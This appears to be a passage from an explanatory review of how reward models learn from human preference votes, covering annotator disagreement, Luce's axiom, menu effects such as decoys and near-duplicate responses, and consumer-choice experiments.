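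The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. A second version of the distributional model, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, did so for 32 percent when the researchers compared mean scores. When they compared scores near the bottom of each response's range, the rate fell to 13 percent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed responses, since the mean scores were no safer than the ordinary model's.

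These ranges need careful interpretation because votes on one pair determine only the gap between the mean scores relative to their combined standard deviation. The model can separate the gap from the standard deviation only by combining many comparisons and assuming a particular shape for the score distributions. It also treats the two scores as independent, although one annotator judges both responses.

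Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticize the method for not recording which annotators like what. Suppose one group values steps 1 and 2 of a task at 1 each and step 3 at 0, while an equally large group values only step 3, also at 1. Every step then has the same range of scores, but doing steps 1 and 2 benefits only the first group, while doing steps 2 and 3 gives each group something it wants. They accept that this doesn't matter when a developer only needs the risk of a single response. For longer tasks, they propose learning a set of complete reward functions that should include one for each group.

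### What an even split can mean

A wide range of scores also doesn't show whether annotators disagree with one another or each annotator's preferences change between occasions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study this question without assuming that anyone has scores. Each annotator has a stable type, which includes lasting values and lasting habits, such as how they read the instructions. When annotators compare A and B, their true response on a given occasion is +1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B, and 0 if they have no strict preference, which includes ties, refusals, and cases where they can't compare the two.

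Three quantities describe the annotators as a whole:

- The mean direction, μ, is the average of all these responses. It equals the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B.
- Persistent disagreement, d, measures how much annotators differ in their usual answers. We average each type's responses over many occasions, then take the variance of those averages across annotators.
- The non-binary share, α, is the proportion of 0 responses.

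If annotators must choose, those with no preference have to pick something. Saravanan and colleagues assume that they flip a fair coin. A then wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the votes, so anonymous votes determine μ. They don't determine d or α, and the values that remain possible are exactly those that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits arise because a type that has no preference a fraction a of the time can't have an average response larger than 1 − a in either direction. Averaging over types gives the first limit. The second follows because squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size. Every value within the limits is possible. In a population where everyone behaves alike, d is 0. In a population made up of people who always prefer A, people who always prefer B, and people who never have a preference, d is as large as the formula allows. Mixing the two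 populations gives every value in between.

A 70–30 vote, for example, gives a μ of 0.4. Between 0 and 60 percent of the responses could be coin flips by people with no preference. If none are coin flips, d could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

A 50–50 vote leaves the most room. Saravanan and colleagues describe three extreme cases that produce it:

| | Everyone wavers | Two fixed camps | Nobody has a preference |
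|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent disagreement, d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-binary share, α | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different annotators disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same annotator disagrees on a second vote | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Annotators choose "no preference" if allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A developer can treat wavering as noise, but two camps may need different chatbots, and a lack of preferences suggests asking a better question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test for telling two of these cases apart using only anonymous forced votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

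It is optimistic to assume that annotators without a preference choose by flipping a fair coin. Suppose that 10 percent of annotators prefer A, 30 percent prefer B, and the other 60 percent have no preference but always pick A because it is shorter. A wins 70 percent of the votes, although three times as many annotators prefer B as prefer A. A developer who doesn't know how annotators without a preference choose may be unable to infer even the sign of μ from the votes.

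### Repeated votes and a "no preference" option

To find d, Saravanan and colleagues have some annotators judge the same pair twice. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If an annotator's average vote is m and their two votes are independent, the product of the two votes averages m². Across all annotators, the average of m² is μ² + d. The product of votes from two different annotators averages μ², so subtracting this from the first average gives d.

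Two votes disagree when their product is −1, which happens with probability (1 − average product)/2. This gives a simple rule:

disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = d/2.

Suppose two different annotators disagree 40 percent of the time, and the same annotator disagrees with their own earlier vote 15 percent of the time. The difference is 25 points, so d is 0.5. The 40 percent rate also implies that μ² is 0.2, which corresponds to a vote of about 72–28. The largest possible d for that vote is 0.8, so most of the disagreement that could be persistent is in fact persistent.

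Repeated votes don't determine α, which in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. If α is 0.3, people contradict themselves only because they are choosing at random. A "no preference" button measures α if people press it exactly when they have no preference, since α is then the share who press it. But the button alone gives no information about d, so a developer needs both repeated votes and the button to learn all three quantities. To distinguish ties from responses that people can't compare, the developer needs two separate buttons.

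Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many votes would be enough. They consider a developer who sets a cutoff for d and another for α, and uses them to sort Q pairs of responses into noise, camps, and missing preferences. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any true value and its cutoff. The chance of sorting any pair wrongly is at most δ if each pair receives at least

- (32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) repeated votes, counting two votes by one annotator as one;
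- (128/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) ordinary votes; and
- (2/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ) votes with a "no preference" button.

For 100 pairs, a Γ of 0.1 and a δ of 5 percent, the formulas give about 30,000 repeated votes, 120,000 ordinary votes and 1,900 votes with the button for each pair. No one will collect that many, but the formulas are worst-case guarantees, and a rough estimate for one pair takes far fewer votes. In the example with 40 and 15 percent, if μ is already well known, 100 annotators voting twice would usually give an estimate of d within about 0.14 of the true value. Since most preference datasets have a single vote per pair, a developer would probably collect the extra votes only for a small sample, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest.

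Their simulations used 512 ordinary votes per pair and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. Only combining all three kinds reliably picked the right reaction. They generated all the votes from the populations constructed in their proofs and used no human data or trained reward models. So the simulations confirm the mathematics and give a rough idea of the sample sizes needed, but they don't test whether annotators behave as the model assumes.

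### Whether repeated votes are independent

The rule for d assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent once we know the annotator's type. An annotator who remembers the first vote may simply repeat it. Suppose this happens with probability c, and the annotator otherwise judges the pair afresh. The rule then gives

d + c × (1 − μ² − d)

instead of d. If everyone wavers and the vote is even, the true d is 0, but annotators who repeat themselves half the time produce an estimate of 0.5. The rates of 40 and 15 percent could also come from a population with no persistent disagreement at all, if annotators repeated their first vote from memory 62.5 percent of the time.

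Waiting longer between the votes weakens annotators' memory of their first vote, but it can make the estimate of d too low instead of too high. Ana may change her mind over a month, or learn something about drug interactions. If half of the annotators in two fixed camps forgot their old view and picked a camp at random before the second vote, the estimate of d would fall from 1 to 0.5. Whether this lower estimate is a mistake depends on how long a preference has to last to be called persistent.

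Two votes per annotator barely test the assumption, because the model only requires that people disagree with themselves no more often than they disagree with others. Even an accurate measurement of how often people disagree with themselves therefore can't show how much memory affects that rate.

A third vote would help, because if the votes are independent given the annotator's type, the first should agree with the third as often as with the second. Agreement that fades with time suggests memory or changing views. A developer could also reword the prompt slightly or swap the order of the responses, so that annotators don't recognize the pair. None of these checks would distinguish someone who made an arbitrary choice once and stuck to it from someone with a firm preference.

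### Choosing among three responses

A developer can know that annotators differ persistently without knowing what each group wants. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) study when anonymous choices can reveal the full distribution of tastes. They assume that each response has known features, such as length or degree of caution, and that an annotator's score for it is a weighted sum of those features. The weights, β, vary from person to person, and each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to choices among more than two responses.

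One choice between two responses per person isn't enough to identify how annotators' weights differ, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half of the annotators have weights β and the other half have weights −β. If the first group chooses a response with probability p, the second chooses it with probability 1 − p, so every vote is split evenly, however large or small β is.

Chidambaram and colleagues, crediting a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, report that under mild conditions it is enough for each annotator to pick the best of three responses once, without ranking the other two. The features also have to vary enough from one set of responses to the next.

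The painkiller answers show why a third response helps. Suppose the short answer is at −1 on a scale of caution, the answer with a warning is at 0, and the list of every side effect is at 1. If nobody cares about caution, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half of the annotators have a weight of 3 on caution and half have −3, about 48 percent choose the short answer, 48 percent choose the long list, and 5 percent choose the answer with a warning. Votes on any two of these answers would be 50–50 in both cases, but the middle answer's share shows how strongly the two groups feel about caution.

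The result depends on the assumed formula for choices, which requires that a third response doesn't change how people weigh the other two. It also depends on describing the responses with the right features. If annotators care about a feature that was left out, the recovered distribution of β may be wrong.

Instead of asking for choices among three answers, a developer can record which votes come from the same person. In the last example, suppose each annotator compares the short answer with the warning, and then the warning with the long list. If nobody cares about caution, a total of 50 percent will choose either the more cautious answer both times or the less cautious one both times. With two strong camps, that share rises to 91 percent. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves a more general result. If people fall into a limited number of types, each with its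 own Bradley–Terry scores, and there are enough linked comparisons, its algorithm accurately estimates most users' scores without knowing their types in advance.

Chidambaram and colleagues also use linked votes in their training method, which estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, trains a language model for every group, and repeats these steps. A second procedure combines the results into one language model that minimizes the worst-off group's loss. How well such methods work in practice depends on how many votes each annotator supplies, since a single vote gives very little information about which group someone is in.

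### Conflict within one person

Even one annotator may not have a single set of values. Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026) models a person who judges decisions by several priorities, each of which ranks the options consistently. For example, someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family. If the choice is between 1,000 strangers and their mother, these priorities conflict, and neither may clearly override the other.

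A forced choice hides this conflict and makes it hard to tell from indifference, such as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Conflict and indifference would both count as 0 in Saravanan and colleagues' model, even though a person who is torn loses something important whichever option a system picks and a person who is indifferent loses nothing. Repeating the question may not expose the conflict, because someone who is torn but always ends up saving their mother gives consistent answers.

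Flanigan and Si identify a further problem with priorities that apply to a whole policy instead of a single case. Suppose someone wants a chatbot to treat two rival political parties alike, by writing jokes about both or refusing to joke about either. They can't say whether a joke about the first party is better than a refusal without knowing what the chatbot does with the second. If forced to answer, they may pick at random, which looks like indifference. A developer could then end up with a chatbot that mocks only one party, the result this person most wanted to avoid.

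No scores for individual responses can represent this preference. Joking about both parties and refusing to joke about either would each need a higher total score than joking about only one. But the two fair policies together contain a joke and a refusal for each party, and so do the two unfair ones. The two pairs therefore have the same combined score, so the fair policies can't both score higher than the unfair ones.

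Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from comparisons made one case at a time, even by a learner that knows in advance that people might have them. Standard score-based models, including Bradley–Terry, correspond to the special case in which a person can judge each case separately and any indecision is noise. Flanigan and Si therefore recommend asking people about their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

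They also simulated people whose priorities do apply case by case but sometimes conflict. When these people had to choose and settled conflicts in ways the learner didn't expect, the learner did much worse by some measures and modestly worse by others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. Real annotators might use such an answer differently, for instance to skip tedious questions.

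## Proofs about choices that depend on the other options

A reward model gives a response the same score regardless of which other responses are offered with it. If the other options do affect what annotators choose, we can learn very little about how from pairwise votes, because every comparison in the data has exactly two options.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about how choices from large and small menus relate. Let T be a menu and S a smaller menu made up of some of the same options. For any option x in S,

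P(x from T) = P(S from T) × P(x from S),

where P(S from T) is the chance that someone choosing from T picks any of the options in S. People who obey the axiom behave as if they first decided whether to pick something from S, and then chose within S exactly as they would if nothing else had been on offer.

The same equation holds for any other option y in S. If we divide the equation for x by the one for y, P(S from T) cancels:

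P(x from T) / P(y from T) = P(x from S) / P(y from S).

The odds of choosing x over y are therefore the same on every menu that contains both, provided no choice probability is zero. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It also implies that scores exist. We can take any option as a reference point and let h(x) be the odds of choosing x over it. The probability of choosing x from a menu is h(x) divided by the sum of h over the menu, and the logarithm of h(x) is a Bradley–Terry score.

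If the axiom held, pairwise votes would be enough to predict choices from menus of any size. Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose the short painkiller answer over the warning, and a third answer gets half of the votes when all three are offered. The other half would still split 60–40, so the short answer would get 30 percent of the votes and the warning 20 percent.

The economist Gerard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's axiom in 1960. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) presents it with buses. Half of all travelers prefer a blue bus to a red one. Two companies run red buses, and travelers split evenly between those too. Since travelers split evenly between any two buses, Luce's axiom gives all three equal scores and predicts that each will attract a third of the travelers when all are available. That would put two thirds of travelers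 on red buses, though only half prefer red. More plausibly, half take the blue bus and a quarter take each red one. The odds of choosing the blue bus over the first company's red bus then change from 1:1 to 2:1 when the second company starts running buses.

Near-duplicates like the two red buses are common among chatbot responses, since a language model can word the same answer in countless ways.

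### Arrow's condition of the same name

Social choice theory, which studies rules for combining many people's preferences, has its own independence of irrelevant alternatives condition, due to Kenneth Arrow. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, define it as requiring that a group's choice between two options depend only on how its members rank those two.

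Luce's condition is a claim about how people choose, and choices from several menus can refute it. Arrow's condition is a requirement on the rule that combines people's rankings. Standard reward training assumes Luce's condition, because its scores imply that the odds of choosing one response over another stay the same whatever other responses are available. But it violates Arrow's condition. When annotators compare every pair equally often, it ranks responses by Borda count, so votes about a third response can decide which of two others scores higher. This happened in the earlier Borda example, where adding the response that listed every side effect put the warning ahead of the short answer.

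### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Experimenters have reported several ways in which people depart from Luce's axiom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, define three of them by what happens to an option's utility when others join the menu:

- The attraction effect, or decoy effect, raises the utility of an option when a clearly worse version of it is present. The painkiller warning may look better beside a garbled version of the same warning.
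- The compromise effect raises the utility of an option that lies between two extremes, as when the warning appears with both the short answer and the list of every side effect.
- The similarity effect lowers the utility of an option when a close substitute is present. A paraphrase of the warning could do this.

### What pairwise votes leave open

Give each option i a base value v_i, and let v_i(j) be the amount that the presence of a rival j adds to it. An option's utility on a menu is its base value plus the effects of all its rivals there, and the probability of choosing it follows the usual logistic formula. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, study this model. On a menu of only i and j, the utility gap is

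v_i − v_j + v_i(j) − v_j(i).

The votes determine this total but none of its parts. If 73 percent choose the warning over the short answer, the total is 1. The warning's base value might be higher by 1, with neither answer affecting the other's value. Or the base values might be equal, and the warning might gain 1 because it looks thorough beside the short answer, an advantage it would lose beside a different rival. We can't learn which is right from more votes on this pair.

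Comparing other pairs doesn't help, because each new pair adds two rival effects but only one probability. With n responses there are n(n − 1) rival effects. The base values add no further freedom, since raising an option's base value by 1 changes choices in the same way as having that option lower every rival's utility by 1. Adding the same constant to every rival effect doesn't change choices, so the model has n(n − 1) − 1 free parameters. The pairs give only n(n − 1)/2 probabilities. For ten responses, that makes 89 parameters and 45 probabilities.

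This model is flexible enough to fit the earlier cycle, in which 73 percent prefer a to b, 73 percent prefer b to c, and 73 percent prefer c to a. If all the base values are 0, and a gains 1 from the presence of b, b gains 1 from c, and c gains 1 from a, then every gap is 1 and the model fits the votes perfectly. This fit is not evidence for the model, because the model can fit any set of pairwise votes as long as none is unanimous.

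The ambiguity matters when predicting choices from a larger menu. With the effects just described, a, b and c all have a utility of 1 when they appear together, so each gets a third of the choices. If a and b each gain a further 2 when the other is present, the three pairwise gaps stay the same, but on the full menu a and b each get 47 percent of the choices and c gets only 6 percent.

Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size never identify the model, whatever that size is. Two sizes are enough if the data cover every menu of both sizes and at least one of the sizes is neither two nor the full set of options. Larger menus help because we can watch what happens when a third option k joins i and j. The log-odds of i against j change by

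v_i(k) − v_j(k),

which contains no base values. Luce's axiom implies that this change is always zero. The compromise effect is even harder to find in pairs. Zhang and colleagues represent it as a joint effect of two rivals on a third option, and a menu of two never contains two rivals.

Pairwise comparisons can reveal some menu effects if the developer assumes more about what causes those effects. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suppose that people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, like the car buyer who thinks of speed in one comparison and safety in another. Each feature has the same weight whenever people notice it. Pairwise votes identify these weights if the developer knows every item's features and the rule that selects which ones people notice, and if the pairs differ in enough different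 ways. The model can produce cycles even though everyone shares one underlying ranking. But the developer has to assume the selection rule, and may infer the wrong weights if that rule is wrong.

### Menu effects and averages over fixed tastes

Even a clear change in the odds doesn't prove that the menu affected anyone's preferences. Debreu's travelers can all have fixed preferences, and the odds still change because the second red bus takes passengers only from the first. The model of rival effects fits the same choices equally well if each red bus lowers the other's utility by log 2, about 0.69. Choices pooled over all travelers therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. Seshadri and colleagues note that an equal mixture of two groups can violate Luce's axiom even when each group obeys it.

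Fixed tastes can also produce what looks like a compromise effect. Suppose 40 percent of annotators rank the short painkiller answer first, the warning second and the full list of side effects last. Another 40 percent rank the warning first. The remaining 20 percent rank the full list first, the short answer second and the warning last. When the choice is between the short answer and the warning, 60 percent choose the short answer and 40 percent the warning. When the full list is added, 40 percent choose the short answer, 40 percent the warning and 20 percent the full list. The short answer and the warning are now tied, although no annotator's ranking has changed.

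Comparing choices across menus partially tests whether preferences are fixed. Someone with a fixed ranking who picks the warning from a large menu would also pick it from any smaller menu that includes it. So if everyone's preferences are fixed, adding an option can never raise another option's share of the choices. Economists call this property regularity. In the example, the warning's share stayed at exactly 40 percent. If it had risen to 45 percent, no mixture of fixed preferences could explain the increase. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, treat the attraction effect as a violation of regularity.

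Similarity effects only lower shares, so they always pass this test. To find out whether a similarity effect is genuine, a developer would need to know which choices come from the same person. A traveler with fixed preferences who takes the first red bus over the blue one won't switch to blue when a second red bus is added. Both checks require menus of more than two options.

### Correlated tastes

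If preferences are fixed but differ between people, a developer may want to know whether the people who like one response also tend to like another. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study this in the probit model, which draws each person's utilities at random from a joint normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each option and a correlation for each pair. Each person picks the option with the highest utility. In Debreu's example, the utilities of the two red buses are almost perfectly correlated.

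Adding the same amount to all of one person's utilities never affects choices, and neither does measuring everyone's utilities in a different unit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues rule out such changes with a normalization, then prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations still predict the same vote on every pair.

If all the means are equal, every pair gets a 50–50 vote, whatever the correlations are. More generally, the vote on two options depends only on the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 of these ratios, but the normalized model has n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 free parameters, so pairwise votes always leave at least one parameter undetermined when n is 3 or more.

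Best-of-three choices remove the ambiguity. Suppose the three buses' utilities have equal means and variances, and the blue bus's utility is independent of the others. When all three are offered, the blue bus is chosen 33 percent of the time if the red buses' utilities are uncorrelated, 43 percent if their correlation is 0.8, and 50 percent if it is 1. The correlation can therefore be inferred from the blue bus's share, but not from pairwise votes.

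The general proof begins by working out how often people hold each ranking of three options. Anyone who prefers j to k either likes j best of the three or puts i above j, so

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three).

Next, we subtract each person's average utility, which leaves two dimensions instead of three. The population is then a cloud of points on a plane. Three lines through a common point, one for each pair of options, cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. We can stretch the plane until the cloud is round. We then use the pairwise votes to find the distance from the cloud's center to each line, and the share of people in each wedge to find the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the means, variances and correlations for the three options, apart from the unit. To extend the result to more options, we match the units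 of triples that share a pair, since the difference in utility between those two options must have the same spread in both triples.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also bound how much data this takes. To estimate every mean and covariance to within ε, their algorithm needs roughly

n² / (ε² γ²⁴)

rankings of three options, times some logarithmic factors, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of any ranking of any three options. They prove that the n²/ε² part is unavoidable, so doubling the number of options or halving the error takes about four times as much data. The dependence on γ is far worse, since halving γ multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Their lower bound contains no such factor, so the true requirement may be much smaller. But even n² is too many when most responses appear in the data only once. A developer would then have to predict the correlations from features of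 the text.

In simulations, the researchers used a person's ranking of four options to predict the same person's choice between two others. When the options had equal means and strongly correlated utilities, a probit model trained on pairs was right 50 percent of the time, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 percent of the time. On real data about jokes, films and sushi, best-of-three training was more accurate than pairwise training but only slightly more accurate than a model that assumes Luce's axiom. On one sushi dataset, the accuracies were 68 percent for best-of-three training, 65 percent for pairwise training and 66 percent for the model that assumes Luce's axiom.

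The correlations mattered more for choosing what to offer. For a two-item sushi menu, the model with Luce's axiom picked fatty tuna and tuna. The best-of-three model picked tuna and sea urchin, which divides diners and appeals more to those who care less for tuna.

These results assume that each person's utilities stay the same on every menu. If a decoy makes an option more attractive, the effect may appear as a false correlation in a probit model fitted to best-of-three choices.

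### Reward models trained on larger menus

Collecting choices from larger menus can do harm if the developer keeps the usual formula. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three messages that guess someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If all three have equal scores, adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" lowers the predicted share choosing "dog" from a half to a third, even though "feline" means the same as "cat".

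This is Debreu's example again, and Xu and colleagues show that it can reverse a learned ranking. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer cats. On the full menu, 30 percent choose "cat", 30 percent choose "feline" and 40 percent choose "dog". The scores that fit these shares put "dog" above "cat" by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If the developer had offered only "dog" and "cat", the scores would have put "cat" ahead by 0.41.

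They also work out when this happens in a simplified setting. There are two kinds of response and two kinds of people, who each want one kind of response and are indifferent among responses of that kind. The starting language model writes all m responses on each menu, and a share ζ of what it writes is the kind the majority wants. If all responses had equal scores, the formula would predict that each kind wins in proportion to its places on the menu. So the majority's kind gets the higher score only if it wins more often than that, which requires the majority to be larger than

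(ζ − ζ^m) / (1 − ζ^m − (1 − ζ)^m).

When ζ is 0.8 and each menu has four responses, this threshold is 66 percent. A majority of 60 percent therefore loses, and with enough data the trained language model almost always writes what the minority wants. The threshold rises with ζ, so the problem gets worse as the starting model gets better at serving the majority. For menus of two, the threshold is 50 percent for every ζ, so any majority wins.

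Xu and colleagues tested this on trained reward models with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The responses came from GPT-3.5, which tended to answer briefly, and GPT-4, which tended to add background. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, instructing it to look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one 30 percent. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time from menus of both two and four responses.

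One reward model learned from 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response. It agreed with the simulated annotators on about 70 percent of test pairs and almost always scored the GPT-4 response higher. Another learned from 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. It was right less than half of the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher, because the three GPT-4 responses split 70 percent of the votes, about 23 percent each, while the single GPT-3.5 response got 30 percent. The published results are for one prompt, though Xu and colleagues report similar results for others.

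Pairwise training largely avoids this failure, because two near-duplicates can't split the vote against a third response unless annotators choose among all three at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that developers often have annotators rank several responses and then convert the rankings into pairs. In the Oppenheimer example, this avoids vote splitting if the 70 percent who want an informative answer rank all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 one.

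Converting a best-of-four choice into pairs does not work. Suppose each annotator sees one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, and the developer counts each choice as a win over the other three. Out of 100 annotators, the 30 who choose GPT-3.5 produce 90 wins over GPT-4. The 70 who choose a GPT-4 response produce only 70 wins over GPT-3.5, because their other wins are over GPT-4 itself. GPT-3.5 then wins 56 percent of the comparisons between the two systems, even though only 30 percent of annotators chose it.

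Pairs also don't help if the training method uses a response's probability as its score. Xu and colleagues examine one such method, inclusive learning, which aims to produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it. If 60 percent prefer the first kind, each response of that kind must be 1.5 times as probable as each response of the second kind. With 10 responses of the first kind and 100 of the second, the language model produces the first kind only 15/115, or 13 percent, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

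### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Near-duplicates can still distort pairwise training by changing what a response is compared with. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the short painkiller answer to the warning, 60 percent prefer it to the full list, and 75 percent prefer the warning to the full list. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the short answer wins 60 percent of its comparisons and the warning wins 57.5 percent, so the short answer gets the highest score. If a paraphrase of the full list is added and nobody's preferences change, the short answer still wins 60 percent, but the warning now wins about 63 percent because it also wins 75 percent of its comparisons with the paraphrase. The warning then gets the highest score.

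In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the existing scores and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard pairwise training is not robust in this sense, even when the votes perfectly represent the population.

To correct for this, they represent each response as a point in a space, using a numerical representation of the text called an embedding, and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Close copies share a region, so together they count about as much as the original did alone. If the full list and its paraphrase each get half of the list's old weight, the warning's win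 rate returns to 57.5 percent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones as long as each annotator's values change smoothly across the space.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with simulated annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions that emphasized romance got the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, those that emphasized art did. With the weights, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the averages. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

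Halpern and colleagues also point out that the method's guarantee holds only relative to the developer's chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. "You can take these together" and "You can't take these together" might be close in an embedding that mostly reflects wording, yet annotators would value them very differently. The smoothness assumption would then fit poorly, and the method would weight a correct answer and a dangerous one as if they were near-copies.

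Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose training the language model toward a maximal lottery instead of using scores. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing responses at random such that no other way would win more than half of the votes against it on average. In the example with the paraphrased list, the maximal lottery always picks the short answer, with or without the paraphrase, because the short answer wins 60 percent of the vote against each of the others. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect how often the lottery picks the other responses. But Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy can change the lottery, no matter how close the copy is. For instance, if the short answer has a near-copy that beats the other answers by the same margins, and 51 percent of annotators prefer the copy to the original, the lottery always picks the copy instead.

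## Experiments on how people compare options

Reward models leave out menu effects, which does no harm if annotators' choices rarely show them. Most experiments on menu effects used consumer goods or gambles, but a few recent ones used chatbot responses or the behavior of AI agents.

### Decoys

In 1977 Luce remarked that regularity, the rule that adding an option can't raise another option's share, was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to refute it. They gave 153 business students choices in six product categories, describing each option with two numbers. One question offered a beer at $1.80 a six-pack with a quality rating of 50 out of 100, a second at $2.60 with a rating of 70, and a third at $3.00, also with a rating of 70. Nobody has a reason to buy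 the third beer, because the second is just as good and costs less. Researchers call such an option a decoy and the option that beats it the target.

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 cases. About 2 percent of choices went to the decoy. The effect was 13 points when the decoy was worse on the target's weaker attribute, like the $3.00 beer, which makes $2.60 look less expensive. It was 4 points when the decoy was worse on the target's stronger attribute. If each student had fixed preferences, adding an option could not raise another option's share, so the decoy must have changed how some students compared the other two options.

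Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The difference was smaller than before, with the target's share at 53 percent without a decoy and 56 percent with one. In 69 of 552 choices a student picked the target only when the decoy was present, and in 40 only when it was absent. About a fifth of the choices therefore switched between the target and its competitor. The decoy can explain only the difference between those two counts, and the rest looks like ordinary wavering. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would hide some of the decoy's effect and some of the wavering.

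The attraction effect became one of the best-known findings in consumer research. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that it mostly disappears when the options are described without numbers. In three of their experiments, some participants saw a number for the chance of winning a gamble or the picture quality of a television, while others saw a partly shaded wheel or a sample image instead.

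| Options | Participants | Display | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for $197 or $516 | 507 | Number | 14% | 28% |
| | | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles for $12 or $33 | 791 | Number | 21% | 37% |
| | | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | Number | 33% | 57% |
| | | Image | 53% | 35% |

The researchers repeated the television experiment online with about 4,000 people. They again found the contrast between numbers and images, but not the drop in the last row.

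Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases where numbers alone described the options. When a picture or a verbal description accompanied the numbers, they found it in two of five. They never found it in the 27 studies where participants tasted a drink, looked at a photograph or otherwise judged at least one attribute without a number. They also failed to replicate five published demonstrations that had used more realistic options.

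Some of these studies were so small that they could have missed a modest effect. But in the 19 designed around realistic products, the target's share rose in three and fell in fourteen, partly because some people chose the decoy. For example, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between cherry and regular grape cut the share choosing regular grape from 53 to 39 percent, perhaps because the weak drink made grape seem less appealing.

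*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect, of which only 11 reliably succeeded. The effect was substantially smaller when the options were presented with pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions. Marupudi (2025) describes a consensus that the effect is robust with numerical options, while results with perceptual options remain inconsistent.

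Annotators compare passages of text, which are more like the verbal descriptions than the price lists. In the closest experiments by Frederick and colleagues, about 165 people made each of four comparisons between films identified by title and a short description. Adding a worse film with the same actor, or a bad sequel, never increased the share of people who chose the better film. These results give developers little reason to expect that adding a garbled copy of the painkiller warning would make annotators like the original more.

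### Compromises

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether people favor an option because it lies between two others. He gave 372 students choices among products such as calculators, where more functions came with a higher chance of needing repair. Across five product categories, an option's share of choices was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

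In one experiment, students chose between two calculator batteries. One lasted 12 hours and had a 2 percent chance of corroding, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4 percent chance. The questionnaire also described a third battery but said it was unavailable. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, 66 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6 percent chance of corroding, only 40 percent did, so the majority chose the 14-hour battery even though the available options were the same.

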